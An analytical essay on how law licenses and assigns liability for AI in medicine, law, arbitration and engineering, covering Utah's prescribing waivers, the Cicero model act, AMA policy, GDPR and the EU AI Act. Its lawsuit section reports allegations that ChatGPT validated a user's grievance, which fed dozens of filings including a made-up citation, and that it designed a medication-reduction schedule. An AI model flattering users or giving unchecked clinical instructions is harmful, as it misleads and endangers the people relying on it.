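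With a licence at the highest level of autonomy, the AI could renew the woman's lisinopril, raise the dose or start a different drug, though not a controlled one. She would first have to acknowledge that no human routinely oversees it. The state could choose to limit the number of patients or require a physician to confirm the first few hundred decisions. The AI could receive a full licence after two years, or earlier if the company applied successfully, provided it performed at least as well as a reasonably prudent clinician.

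The 90-day default has a sensible purpose, since a board that dislikes AI could otherwise stall an application indefinitely without giving a reason. But the default makes patients bear the risk of a delay they didn't cause. The FDA also has target dates for reviewing new drugs, but missing one doesn't put a drug on sale. A legislature could deter delay by refunding the company's fee or letting the company ask a court for a decision.

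Another provision, which would affect the county for much longer, would bar the state from adopting any general rule or benchmark that materially restricts AI providers, or makes it materially harder for them to enter the market, without the approval of two-thirds of a nine-member board, or six votes. The governor appoints all nine members and can remove any of them at any time. Four are licensed health professionals, one represents the public, and four have expertise in fields such as technology, ethics or health administration. Those last four could block any such restriction even if the other five members supported it.

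The state would also need substantial evidence of a safety risk before it adopted such a rule. This evidence is hard to get when serious harm is rare, because detecting even a doubling of the rate can take a trial of thousands of patients. Until somebody runs such a trial, Bergman and colleagues would keep the AI under supervision, but the Cicero act could leave the state unable to adopt a general rule requiring it. The state could still deny, restrict or suspend one company's licence without the board's vote.

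Suspending an AI is harder than suspending a doctor. A doctor who loses her licence may leave a couple of thousand patients looking for a new doctor, whereas an AI might be treating everyone in the county, and they would all lose it on the same day. The Cicero act requires a plan for this, under which the company transfers its patient records within 72 hours, but the records won't help much if no one is available to use them. Regulators who know this may wait too long to suspend an AI.

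### Authorising a function

The AMA published its own framework in October 2026. *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026) quotes its principle: "Clinical authority should be earned through evidence and maintained through demonstrated performance." *AMA releases governance framework for agentic AI in healthcare* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the framework adds four questions about which tasks an AI may perform, in which situations, and who is accountable for it.

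A footnote defines licensure as permission for an AI system to work "in a defined clinical capacity, not licensure to practice medicine". On this view, a regulator might authorise an AI to renew lisinopril for stable patients without making it a physician. The Cicero act would license a provider that has a legal relationship with the patient and may do anything within its class that it has shown it can do. Bressman and colleagues' position is closer to the AMA's than their title suggests, since they would list the functions that each AI may perform.

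The difference between licensing a person and authorising a function matters less for a single task than for the rest of the patient's care. Renewing a prescription is easy to define and fairly easy to test. But *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) points out that physicians also use an expiring prescription to bring a patient in for a check-up. If a state authorises one AI for renewals and another for blood tests, each could do its job perfectly while nobody notices that the patient has lost ten kilos. A physician's licence makes her responsible for the patient as well as the task. A regulator that authorises functions would have to assign that responsibility to somebody separately.

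Azra Bihorac, a physician who writes Nonalgorithmic, objects that a board can examine a doctor and ask her to explain a choice, whereas the Cicero act would give a provider licence to a company while software makes the decisions. The company would have to name a physician as medical director, but that role alone would not make the physician professionally liable for what the AI does. In a brief that followed its framework, the AMA proposed dividing liability among developers, health systems and physicians.

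The AMA has also taken firmer positions. In November it announced a policy that AI cannot be licensed as a physician, which is consistent with the footnote. AMA's *Resolution 1 (A-26)* (2026), proposed in March, goes much further by calling for model laws that say AI will not substitute for a physician in prescribing or managing care, and that prevent the national federation of medical boards from enabling independent licences for AI. Under such a law, an AI could never gain the authority to prescribe on the basis of evidence, contrary to the October principle.

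### What states allow and forbid

No state has passed the Cicero act. Legislators introduced earlier versions in Idaho and Iowa in 2026, but neither passed. The Iowa bill used the same new provider type and much of the same wording. ALEC, a group that circulates model bills among state legislators, posted the text as a draft titled *Clinical AI Services Act*. The draft becomes official ALEC policy only if the group's task force and board approve it.

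Several states have moved the other way, at least for particular uses. AMA's *Issue brief state legislative update AI health care* lists laws on AI in clinical care in Texas and Utah, and on AI in mental health in Illinois, Nevada and Utah. These are some of the main measures on each side:

| Measure | Effect | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Utah's waivers | Let named companies' AI prescribe or renew certain drugs | In force, temporary |
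| Healthy Technology Act | Would let AI prescribe with state and FDA permission | In committee as of April 2026 |
| Illinois therapy law | Forbids AI to provide therapy, but lets therapists use it for support | In force since August 2025 |
| Nevada mental-health law | Forbids companies to offer AI as a provider of mental-health care | In force since July 2025 |
| California insurance law | Requires a clinician to make any denial based on medical need | In force since January 2025 |
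| California law on titles | Forbids AI to imply that it is a licensed clinician | In force since January 2026 |

Utah appears on both lists, but its mental-health law mainly requires chatbots to disclose that they are AI and limits what companies may do with users' data. Texas lets clinicians use AI in diagnosis if they review its output and tell the patient. JD Supra's *New Year, New AI Rules* warns hospitals and other users of AI not to assume that the vendor is responsible for complying with such laws.

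The insurance laws treat AI approvals differently from AI denials. Most of the state laws on prior authorisation, in which an insurer decides in advance whether to pay, still let AI assist reviewers or speed up approvals, according to Cooley's *Will AI Be Your New Doctor?* (2025). This makes sense if a wrong denial deprives a patient of treatment while a wrong approval mostly costs the insurer money. The same rule would not work for prescriptions, because a wrongly approved renewal can put a patient in hospital. In June 2026 the AMA adopted a policy against replacing physician review with AI in coverage decisions, and called on insurers to disclose how their AI reaches a denial.

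The therapy bans are blunter. The Illinois law has no exception for an AI that outperforms therapists, whatever trials show. It protects people from untested products, but someone who can't find a therapist can still talk to a general chatbot that doesn't claim to offer therapy. The Cicero Institute's main argument for licensing is that people will use AI for their health whatever legislatures do, so a state can only choose whether they do so inside a regulated system. This argument supports having some licence, but not one that a company receives by default.

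States are considering more than 250 bills that affect clinical AI, according to Penn LDI. Bergman and colleagues want Congress to set a national standard of competence that binds the states, while letting states set rules on supervision, transparency and insurance coverage. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI regulation but dropped it from the final budget law. Bergman notes that the president can't override state laws by executive order, so differing state rules will probably remain until Congress acts.

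### Europe, Britain and China

The European Union also regulates products and practitioners separately. Companies need certification for most diagnostic software, and each country decides who may practise medicine. The EU's AI Act will require that people can effectively oversee AI used in such devices, though this requirement does not yet apply. Certification can nevertheless cover AI that makes decisions alone within a narrow task. In 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained certification for software that reports on normal chest X-rays without a radiologist.

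Britain has moved in a similar way. In 2025 NICE, which advises the National Health Service on treatments, conditionally recommended DERM for use while hospitals collect more evidence. The software can rule out skin cancer without a dermatologist's review. China is stricter about consultations. Its 2022 rules for online medicine prohibit AI from replacing doctors or generating prescriptions automatically, although the government strongly promotes AI that assists doctors.

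### Whom a licence protects

Under the Cicero act's statement of purpose, regulators are to serve patients' health, not the incomes of established professions. The clause reflects a reasonable suspicion that medical rules protect physicians' incomes, since every rule requiring a physician's signature creates work for the AMA's members. In the woman's county, such a rule could leave her without tablets.

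Bihorac answers that the act's own limit on damages, two-thirds rule and insurance provisions serve the economic interests of AI companies. In *Unleashing Clinical AI*, the Cicero Institute openly promised legal certainty for investors and a way for startups to operate "without waiting for multi-year federal device clearances".

Bressman defends licensing by pointing to its history. In the late nineteenth century, patients chose among badly trained practitioners and worthless remedies, and states introduced licences in response. In 1910 the Flexner Report showed how much the quality of medical schools varied, and the reforms that followed gave doctors a common standard of training. Bressman sees Utah's pilots as a return to the earlier disorder, with each company proposing its own benchmarks and promising to study the results later.

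The same history also supports the critics. The AMA encouraged the Flexner study, and many schools closed in the years around it, including five of the seven that trained Black doctors. Patients got fewer but better-trained physicians, and some communities lost most of the doctors who would have served them. A licence can protect both patients and incumbents, so showing that physicians benefit from a rule doesn't show that patients would be safer without it.

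A more useful test is whether new evidence could change the rule. Requiring a physician's approval until an AI has safely handled a few thousand renewals passes this test, provided somebody counts the harms and the state acts on them. A permanent ban on AI prescribing fails it. The Cicero act's presumption that AI care is authorised "unless a specific, data-backed safety risk is identified" also fails if nobody has to collect enough data to identify one. The act does require companies to report their performance every year and to disclose deaths and serious harm. But the companies would be reporting on themselves, and those requirements don't include a comparison group of similar patients that would show whether the AI had caused the harm.

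## How the law treats AI in other professions and in automated decisions

Legal practice has no equivalent of the FDA, so an American company can sell legal software without first showing a regulator that it works. But the company may not practise law. Every state has rules against unauthorised practice, which reserve the practice of law for licensed lawyers, with some exceptions. People without a licence may represent themselves but generally may not advise or represent anyone else.

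The Utah Supreme Court's *Workgroup Meeting* (2026), a draft report by a working group on legal technology, quotes the state's definition of legal practice, which includes advising a person or drafting documents for her by "applying the law" to her "facts and circumstances". Under this definition, a website may explain how evictions work, but a person needs a licence to tell a tenant that her landlord missed a deadline. Chatbots constantly give this kind of advice, and the report accepts that using ChatGPT for personal legal advice and court filings would probably count as unauthorised practice.

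The rule that only licensed people may practice law is older than software. *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) describes an 1841 case in which the Illinois Supreme Court rejected a brief because an unlicensed agent had signed it. The judges said that licensing protected the client from "the mistakes, the ignorance, and unskillfulness of pretenders". Yet the rule applies regardless of skill, so the legal products that beat lawyers at research in the Vals AI test have no more right to advise a client than a chatbot that invents cases.

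Regulators seldom enforce the rules against unauthorised practice of law. The Utah draft notes that tax software also applies law to a customer's facts, and nobody proposes to ban it. The draft also cites scholars who found that lawyers report unauthorised practice more often than consumers do, which suggests that complaints are often more about competition than harm.

### Lawsuits over legal software

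In January 1999 a federal court in Texas banned the sale of Quicken Family Lawyer, a program that helped people fill in wills and leases. Within months the Texas legislature had exempted software that clearly states it is no substitute for an attorney's advice, and an appeals court lifted the ban. This exemption predates ChatGPT by more than two decades, though the Utah draft calls it recent.

DoNotPay, which advertised itself as "the world's first robot lawyer", planned to have an AI feed lines to a defendant in traffic court through an earpiece. Its founder dropped the plan in early 2023, saying that state bar officials had threatened him with prosecution. An Illinois law firm, MillerKing, sued the company for unauthorised practice of law, but a judge dismissed the case because the firm could not show that DoNotPay had harmed it.

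The Federal Trade Commission, which polices false advertising, was more successful against DoNotPay. It alleged that the company had never tested whether its AI performed as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay paid $193,000 and agreed not to claim that its AI performs that well unless it has evidence. This approach is more useful than the licensing rule for judging AI, because a company with good evidence could make the claim, whereas evidence is no defence to a charge of unauthorised practice.

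Nippon Life's suit against OpenAI, still pending in a federal court in Chicago in October 2026, tests whether the licensing rule applies to the developer of a general chatbot. According to Kalish's account of the allegations, Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability claim in January 2024 and wanted to reopen it a year later. Her lawyer told her the release she had signed ruled this out. She uploaded their correspondence to ChatGPT and asked whether she had been "gaslit". It answered yes, so she fired her lawyers and used it to write more than 60 court filings, which included a made-up citation.

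Nippon accuses OpenAI of practising law without a licence, interfering with the settlement and helping Dela Torre abuse the courts. In its complaint, quoted in ABA Journal's *OpenAI sued for practicing law without a license*, Nippon says that ChatGPT "encouraged and reinforced" her wish to challenge the settlement. OpenAI replies that a program that predicts words can't intend anything and that users are responsible for misuse, according to Law360's *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America v. OpenAI Foundation et al* (2026). Nippon answers that OpenAI is responsible for its product and for how it trained that product.

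Kalish accuses OpenAI of inconsistency for praising ChatGPT as a help to people without lawyers while calling it a mere word predictor. The accusation is a little unfair, since a legal textbook can be very helpful without having any intent. But intent matters mainly to the claims about interference and abuse of the courts, and whether ChatGPT gave Dela Torre legal advice depends on the content of its responses to her.

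Nippon's licensing claim has two other problems. Nippon sued under a nineteenth-century statute about unlicensed individuals, but Illinois has had a separate law against corporations providing legal services since 1917, and Kalish considers that law the obvious fit. Nippon was also Dela Torre's opponent, while the 1841 judges said the rule protected clients. Nippon did have to pay to answer the filings, so its injury is clearer than MillerKing's was. If it wins on this claim, developers may have to stop chatbots from applying law to a user's facts, however accurate the advice. The same question could arise in medicine. In October, the parents of a woman with epilepsy alleged that ChatGPT had effectively practised medicine by designing a schedule for reducing her medication (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*).

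### Who holds the licence

In 2020 Utah's supreme court opened a "sandbox" in which companies could offer legal services that the rules would otherwise forbid. It authorised one service with little or no lawyer involvement, but the company withdrew before launching it. Three companies with some lawyer involvement offered software-based services, including contract review and help with clearing criminal records. The sandbox had two full-time staff, and the working group concluded that the sandbox's data were too limited to show much. As with prescription renewals, nobody had comparable figures for how often licensed professionals harm their clients.

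The working group now recommends abandoning advance approval for legal technology and relying on disclaimers. Its April version (*Workgroup Meeting*, 2026) would have let an "electronic nonlawyer" draft documents but not recommend a course of action based on a person's facts. For example, it could have written a tenant's claim for her deposit but not told her whether to file it. The August version drops this limit and would let software provide legal services if the software warned users that it was not a lawyer, that it could make mistakes, and that their conversations were not confidential and could be used in a lawsuit.

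Those warnings may address the wrong misunderstanding. At a meeting in March, the group discussed whether users wrongly think they are talking to a lawyer. The discussion suggested that the bigger problem is people not knowing when they need legal advice, which a disclaimer doesn't fix. The warning about confidentiality is more useful, because courts have disagreed about whether conversations with AI are protected. In *United States v. Heppner*, a federal court in New York held that attorney-client privilege does not cover conversations with Anthropic's Claude, because Claude is not an attorney. Other courts have protected some litigants' use of AI under a separate rule that covers preparation for a case.

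Colorado took a more cautious approach in September 2025, with what ABA Journal called a "first-of-its-kind" policy. Its regulator will not prosecute providers that meet certain conditions, including clear disclosures and oversight by a lawyer or through quality checks. The three-year policy excludes matters involving jail, safety or child custody. New York legislators, by contrast, are considering limits on professional advice from chatbots, and those limits could shut down a tool for tenants trying to recover their deposits.

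England and Wales regulate specific legal activities rather than legal practice as a whole. Anyone, including a chatbot's developer, may give legal advice, but only authorised people and firms may conduct litigation. Garfield.Law therefore needed approval from the Solicitors Regulation Authority to pursue unpaid debts through the small claims court. The regulator announced the approval in May 2025 and called Garfield.Law the first purely AI-based firm it had authorised.

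The approval is narrower than that description suggests. According to the SRA's news release, Garfield "is not autonomous" and takes each step only after the client approves it. It can't propose case law, which language models are especially likely to invent. The firm must have insurance, and named solicitors are accountable for everything the system produces. By Garfield's own count, clients had started more than 600 claims, according to Slaughter and May's *First court case win for AI powered law firm*. In Garfield's first reported victory, over a £7,000 debt, the AI prepared the documents but a human barrister argued the case (The Lawyer Portal (2026)).

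| Arrangement | Who holds the licence | Which professional must be involved |
|---|---|---|
| Utah's sandbox | The company, with the court's authorisation | Varies with the service |
| Utah's draft exception | Nobody | None, though the group is still debating this |
| Texas exemption | Nobody | None |
| Colorado's policy | Nobody; the regulator declines to prosecute | A lawyer, or someone checking quality |
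| Arizona's business licence | The firm, which may have owners who aren't lawyers | A lawyer responsible for compliance |
| Garfield | The firm | Named solicitors |

The AI itself does not hold a licence in any of these arrangements. Garfield shows that a regulator can keep a professional answerable without requiring them to approve every document first. That would matter if, as the legal writer Richard Susskind predicts, a human in the loop "will more likely diminish than improve performance" by the early 2030s (quoted in Rose, 2026, *Susskind*). His prediction closely resembles Emanuel and colleagues' but has even less evidence behind it, because few studies have compared legal AI with lawyers who can overrule it, and hardly any have tracked what happened to clients.

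### When advice is speech

Most legal advice consists of words, so an American law against unlicensed advice may restrict free speech. The main authority is now the US Supreme Court's *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026). Kaley Chiles, a licensed counsellor who only talks to her clients, challenged a Colorado law that forbids counsellors from trying to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity. In March the justices held, eight to one, that the law as applied to her restricted speech based on its viewpoint. They told the lower courts to apply a much stricter test, which few laws pass.

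The ruling leaves professional licences in place. The Court said that licensing laws have traditionally governed professionals' qualifications rather than dictating their point of view. It also distinguished malpractice suits, which require proof that a breach of duty injured someone. It is therefore probably legally safer for a state to require advisers to be qualified, or to let injured clients sue, than to ban particular advice. For example, a law forbidding chatbots to discourage vaccination would be much more vulnerable to challenge than one requiring anybody who gives medical advice to pass an examination.

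Many rules about AI fall between these two. Illinois, for example, bars AI from providing therapy, regardless of the viewpoint it expresses. Justice Elena Kagan, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, wrote that a law that restricts speech on a subject without favouring a viewpoint would raise a harder question. Six months before *Chiles*, a federal appeals court had applied a more lenient test to New York's rule against unauthorised legal practice, in a case about volunteers who wanted to advise people sued over debts. The Supreme Court's reasoning in *Chiles* makes that ruling less secure.

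Critics fear the decision will have a much wider effect. Ketanji Brown Jackson, the only dissenter, said it could weaken states' power to regulate medical care "in any respect", and the legal scholar Erwin Chemerinsky warned in SCOTUSblog that it could endanger countless rules about professional speech. *How Litigants Are Testing Conversion Therapy Ruling's Scope* (Graves, Weinstein and Hedlin, 2026) reports that Elon Musk's company xAI used similar free-speech arguments to challenge a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination. Colorado repealed the relevant provisions in May, so the court may never rule on those arguments.

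Courts have also not settled whether a chatbot's output is anyone's protected speech. A federal judge in Florida declined to treat it as protected speech early in a 2025 case, though users could argue that they have a right to receive the advice. Even a broad reading of *Chiles* would do little to shield an AI that prescribes, because the Court stressed that all Chiles does is speak. An AI that tells the woman to keep taking her lisinopril does roughly the same, but one that sends a renewal to the pharmacy authorises the sale of a drug, which a state can regulate as conduct.

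### Arbitrators and judges

Two companies in a dispute can agree to let a private arbitrator decide it, so arbitration should be one of the easier places to try an AI judge. In November 2025, the American Arbitration Association launched an AI arbitrator for construction disputes that need no hearing. Both sides must agree to use it. The AI reads the documents and summarises each side's claims, and the parties can say whether it has understood them. It then drafts a decision with reasons. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, changes it if necessary, and signs the final award.

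Despite its name, the service therefore relies on a professional working with AI. Letting the parties correct the summary is valuable because they may notice a missing fact that neither the AI nor the arbitrator could know about. The value of the arbitrator's review is harder to judge. The Association would need to show how often arbitrators change the draft and whether experts prefer the changed version when they don't know where each version came from.

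The human signature also makes the award easier to enforce. A winner who doesn't get paid has to ask a court to enforce the award, and some countries' laws clearly exclude software arbitrators. French law, for example, requires arbitrators in domestic cases to be natural persons. The US Federal Arbitration Act does not explicitly require a human arbitrator, but companies may not want to spend months on a dispute before finding out whether a court will enforce a software arbitrator's award.

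Public courts are stricter. Guidance for judges in England and Wales, updated in October 2025, accepts AI for tasks such as summarising documents but advises against using it for legal research and analysis. Judges remain personally responsible for whatever they issue. Interim guidance for US federal courts, from July 2025, also cautions against delegating decisions to AI. China's Supreme People's Court said in 2022 that AI may never replace judges in deciding cases, however advanced the technology becomes. Under that rule, GPT-5's perfect score on the car-accident case would not allow it to replace a judge.

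Requiring a judge to make the decision doesn't ensure that the judge checks the AI's work. In 2025 two US federal judges withdrew orders containing serious errors, and later explained that an intern and a law clerk had used AI to draft them. Both orders had gone out without the usual review in chambers. The judges could still be held to account, which is an important part of the case for human judges.

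### The engineer's seal

Engineering has a stricter version of the signature rule. In the United States, a licensed engineer generally has to seal the drawings for a large building before a city will approve them. She may seal only work done under her "responsible charge", which broadly means she directed and supervised it. Sealing somebody else's finished design is misconduct, even if the design is flawless.

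Even if an AI has designed 10,000 steel connections without a failure, the city will reject its next drawing if it lacks an engineer's seal. An engineer who seals it after only a glance can lose her licence. She has to direct the AI and check its work closely enough that the design counts as her own work. This requirement applies however low the AI's error rate is, so the AI remains an aid. If it produces a design in one minute and she needs two hours to check it, she can seal about four designs in an eight-hour day.

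The 1981 collapse of two walkways at the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, which killed 114 people, shows what such a rule does and doesn't achieve. The original design hung both walkways from the same long rods, but a change during construction hung the lower walkway from the upper one. The connections under the upper walkway had to carry the weight of both, about twice the original load. The engineering firm approved the drawings without anyone calculating whether the connections could bear that load.

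Missouri revoked the licences of the two engineers responsible, and a court rejected the argument that they could leave the connections to the steel fabricator. The rule established who was answerable for the 114 deaths, but it did not ensure that anyone did a fairly simple calculation. Software could do that calculation for every drawing, and the rule does not prohibit engineers from using it. A state that trusted the software more could stop requiring an engineer to direct each design for standard connections but still hold a named engineer responsible for them, much as the SRA holds solicitors responsible for Garfield's output.

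### Decisions by machine in Europe and Britain

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. This applies to a bank refusing a loan as well as to a hospital refusing treatment. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

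The word "solely" seems to let a company avoid the rule by having an employee click "approve". The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor SCHUFA score. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated a probability and that the bank had made the decision. The court held that the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it.

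The court looked at how much a decision really depends on the AI, which is sensible because reviewers often follow bad suggestions. The judgment may also apply to professionals. If a hospital's physicians sign 999 of every 1,000 AI recommendations, a patient could argue that the AI is making the decisions. But the court gave no threshold, and physicians might agree that often because the AI is nearly always right.

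Britain has loosened its version. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, replaced the general restriction with permission subject to safeguards. The organisation must tell people about the decision, let them object, and provide human intervention if they ask. A decision counts as automated if it involves no "meaningful" human involvement, so a reflexive click should not count. Health data and other sensitive information keep stronger protection, so the change matters more for loans than for prescriptions:

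| | AI alone refuses a loan | AI alone renews a prescription |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Needs a contract that requires it, a law or explicit consent | Needs explicit consent, or a law serving a substantial public interest |
| UK | Generally allowed, with safeguards | Much as in the EU |

Data protection law in Europe therefore allows AI to treat patients on its own if they consent, as the woman on lisinopril could. National rules about who may prescribe would still prevent it.

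The EU's AI Act adds duties for the people who build and use "high-risk" systems. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it. Developers must also make overseers aware of automation bias. Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve each decision, except in some uses of biometric identification, where two people must confirm a match. In 2026, EU lawmakers postponed the start, so Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as credit scoring, hiring and courts, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

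### Does required oversight protect anyone?

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, thinks that rules requiring human oversight often fail. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and found that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require. People defer to bad recommendations and override good ones, and training or explanations don't reliably fix this. He also argues that requiring oversight can make matters worse, because a government can defend a faulty algorithm by pointing to the caseworker who has the final say, and then blame the caseworker when the algorithm goes wrong.

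The bail judges' poor overrides and the Kano health workers' failure to filter the AI's advice support Green's first objection. Emanuel and colleagues conclude that the AI should decide alone, but Green wants an agency to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and to show with evidence that its planned form of oversight works. The agency could go ahead only after the public had a chance to review the proposal.

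In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price agree that legislators often add a person to an automated process without thinking about what that person can do. But correcting errors is only one possible reason to include someone. A person may also be there to explain the decision, treat the subject with respect, slow the process down or keep it running when the software fails. So a caseworker might be worth having even if they never improve the algorithm's accuracy. Crootof and colleagues want the law to specify the person's job and give them the time, training and authority to do it.

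Removing people can also do great damage. From 2015, Australia's "Robodebt" scheme compared welfare recipients' reported earnings with averages from their annual tax records, and sent demands for repayment with little human checking. Someone who had worked for half the year and properly claimed benefits for the other half could appear to have cheated. The government unlawfully claimed about A$1.7 billion from more than 400,000 people. A caseworker looking at payslips could have caught many of these errors. But Robodebt automated a method far worse than a competent human's, so it is weak evidence about the effects of removing people from a good one.

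Green's demand for evidence is a better rule than either a permanent human veto or unchecked automation, because it lets the amount of human oversight differ between systems. Under this rule, Utah would need to measure how many of its prescribing AI's mistakes physicians catch, and how many good renewals they delay, before relying on them to make the system safer.

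## Who is liable and who gets paid when no professional decides

Utah's waiver lets an AI renew prescriptions, but it leaves open who pays if a renewal injures someone. Suppose a woman taking lisinopril has been vomiting for three days, and the AI renews her prescription without asking whether she has been ill. Her kidneys fail, and she spends two weeks in hospital with dangerously high potassium. American law gives her two main ways to seek compensation, negligence and product liability, but both are hard to apply when software made the decision.

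### Negligence and defective products

To win a negligence claim, she must show that someone owed her a duty of care, fell below the required standard, and injured her as a result. Malpractice is negligence by a professional. A physician must do what a reasonably competent physician in the same specialty would have done, which other physicians usually establish by testifying. Software has no legal duty of care, so she would have to show that a person or company was careless in designing, testing or supervising it. A developer that tested carefully might win even if its AI made a mistake that no competent physician would make.

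A court could instead hold the AI's decision itself to the physician's standard, but this can expose the safer option to more liability. Suppose physicians get 200 of 10,000 renewals wrong, and 150 of those are mistakes a competent physician might make. The other 50 could support a claim. Suppose an AI gets only 100 wrong, but 80 are mistakes no competent physician would make. The AI makes half as many errors but faces 80 valid claims instead of 50, because courts in negligence cases judge each decision separately and give no credit for a low overall error rate.

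Product liability makes a manufacturer pay for injuries from a defective product, sometimes even if it was careful. American courts have long disagreed about whether software is a product or a service. If it is a product, she still has to show a defect, and in many states that means describing a safer design that the developer could have used. That is easy here because the AI could have asked about vomiting. It would be much harder if the AI had asked, received the right answer and given it too little weight.

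A doctor's involvement also helps protect the manufacturer from liability. Makers of drugs and devices can usually meet their duty to warn patients by warning the physician. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes a wrongful-death case in Alabama about software that screened for heart abnormalities. The developer avoided liability because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. Without a doctor, that defence is much weaker. Sermo's *Who is responsible when AI makes a medical mistake?* cites *Raine v. OpenAI*, a suit over the death of Adam Raine, a ChatGPT user. No physician was involved, so the dispute is about whether the product was defective or lacked adequate safeguards.

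### One bad renewal under four arrangements

| Arrangement | Whom she would probably sue | Ground | Who insures the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A physician approves every renewal | The physician and her employer, perhaps the developer | Malpractice; defective product | Mainly the physician's malpractice insurer |
| A physician reads one file in twenty | The company running the service, perhaps the physician | Negligent design or supervision; defective product | The company's insurer, if its policy covers AI |
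| The developer holds the licence | The developer | Malpractice, as if it were a clinician | Its compulsory insurance, then a small bond |
| A state waiver applies and no physician approves | The company with the waiver | Unsettled | Whatever policy the company has bought |

A physician who approved the renewal is normally responsible for it, according to Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*. The file had no record of vomiting, so the case would depend on whether a competent physician would have noticed that nobody had asked about it.

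A claim against the physician is much harder to make when she reviews only a sample of the files. She never sees 19 out of 20 of them, and she may owe no duty to a patient she never treated. The patient could argue that she had read other files with the same gap and done nothing about it. But no court or profession has settled how many files a careful supervisor reads, so neither the patient nor the physician can know in advance who would win.

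The third arrangement is the Cicero Institute's model act. If a patient reasonably relies on a licensed AI, the act creates a provider–patient relationship, with a professional duty and civil liability. The patient could therefore sue the company for malpractice without having to prove that it designed the software carelessly. The company would have to carry insurance comparable to a human specialist's, such as $1 million per incident and $3 million in total. It would also have to post a bond of at least $50,000 and stay insured for a year beyond the deadline for malpractice suits, in case it closes.

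The Cicero Institute says this gives patients a recourse they lack with consumer apps, and that is broadly true for a single injury. But a fault in an AI can injure many people at once. If 100 patients had valid claims of $500,000 each, $3 million would cover 6% of the total. The act tells the state to consider the number of patients, so a sensible regulator would require far more coverage than the $3 million in the example.

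Utah's waiver comes without such a statute. Doctronic has a malpractice policy that explicitly covers its AI, and its co-founder Adam Oskowitz told IT Brief UK that "we will take the risk". That partly answers the consumer group Public Citizen (2026), which complained to Utah that AI health companies are trying to avoid the accountability clinicians face. But a liability policy pays only what the company legally owes. Michelle Mello told Stanford Law School that courts have not worked out whether such a company has the same responsibility as a doctor, mostly because nobody has asked them to. JD Supra's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* suggests that Doctronic's policy may influence how courts decide.

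Doctronic charged $4 per renewal at launch, according to Gizmodo's *Utah Becomes First State to Let AI Prescribe Medication*. If a successful claim cost $500,000 on average, one claim in every 125,000 renewals would use up all of the revenue, so claims would have to be rarer than that. By the rule of three, showing that they are would take about 375,000 renewals without a claim. An insurer that covers the AI today is therefore relying mostly on judgment about low-risk drugs.

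### The AMA's way of dividing the blame

On 29 October 2026 the AMA published a brief that tries to divide responsibility before the courts do. It says accountability should follow "each party's authority, access to information, and ability to prevent or mitigate harm", as quoted by Nonalgorithmic. Developers would be responsible for what they design, health systems for where and how they use it, and physicians for the clinical judgment they can meaningfully exercise. Vaidya (2026) reports in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* that the AMA thinks it unfair to rely on physicians to prevent harm when they have no say in much of how others build and use the AI.

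In the lisinopril case, the developer decided which questions the AI asks, so it had the authority to prevent the harm and could have done so with little effort. The hospital could have tested the AI on patients with recent illnesses. The approving physician had the authority to refuse but did not know about the patient's vomiting. Under the brief's principle, most of the loss should fall on the developer, which seems right. If the file had mentioned the vomiting, more of the loss should fall on the physician.

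Contracts can undo this division. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the brief also targets indemnification clauses. In such a clause, a hospital might promise to reimburse the developer for any damages, which would give the developer less reason to fix the fault.

In November the AMA went further and called for laws protecting physicians from liability when AI used as intended injures patients. It also wants AI companies to carry adequate insurance and disclose their products' limitations, and wants hospitals and insurers to be held responsible for errors by AI they require doctors to use. The extent of physicians' protection would depend on what "as intended" means. If it includes checking the AI's work, a physician who signs without reading would not be protected. If it only means following the on-screen instructions, the law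 would remove much of a physician's reason to check.

The AMA wants physicians to keep the final decision, but it doesn't emphasise that, under its own principle, this authority brings responsibility. Physicians can reasonably refuse blame for facts they could not see, but it would be hard to justify both requiring their signature and giving them broad immunity. Other groups also want to shift responsibility. Bettelheim reports that hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor AI, while the device makers' association AdvaMed opposes monitoring rules that ignore a product's actual risk.

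### A damages cap and a shielded director

During the provisional period, the Cicero act would cap the non-economic damages, such as compensation for pain, that injured patients can recover from a company that substantially complies with the act. Each state would set the cap. It wouldn't apply to economic losses, such as hospital bills and lost wages, or to cases of gross negligence, recklessness or wilful misconduct.

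Suppose the woman is retired and has $200,000 in medical costs and $600,000 in non-economic damages. A $250,000 cap on non-economic damages would reduce her award from $800,000 to $450,000. A surgeon who lost her career to the same error could still recover millions in lost earnings, so the cap mostly hurts people who earn little.

Many states already cap these damages in suits against doctors. Utah's cap is $450,000 for most cases. A state that used the same cap for AI would treat developers no better than doctors. A lower cap would be hard to defend, because it would apply in the years with the least evidence that the AI is safe. The Cicero Institute says the cap will encourage companies to enter the market, but a company with good evidence of safety should be able to buy insurance without it.

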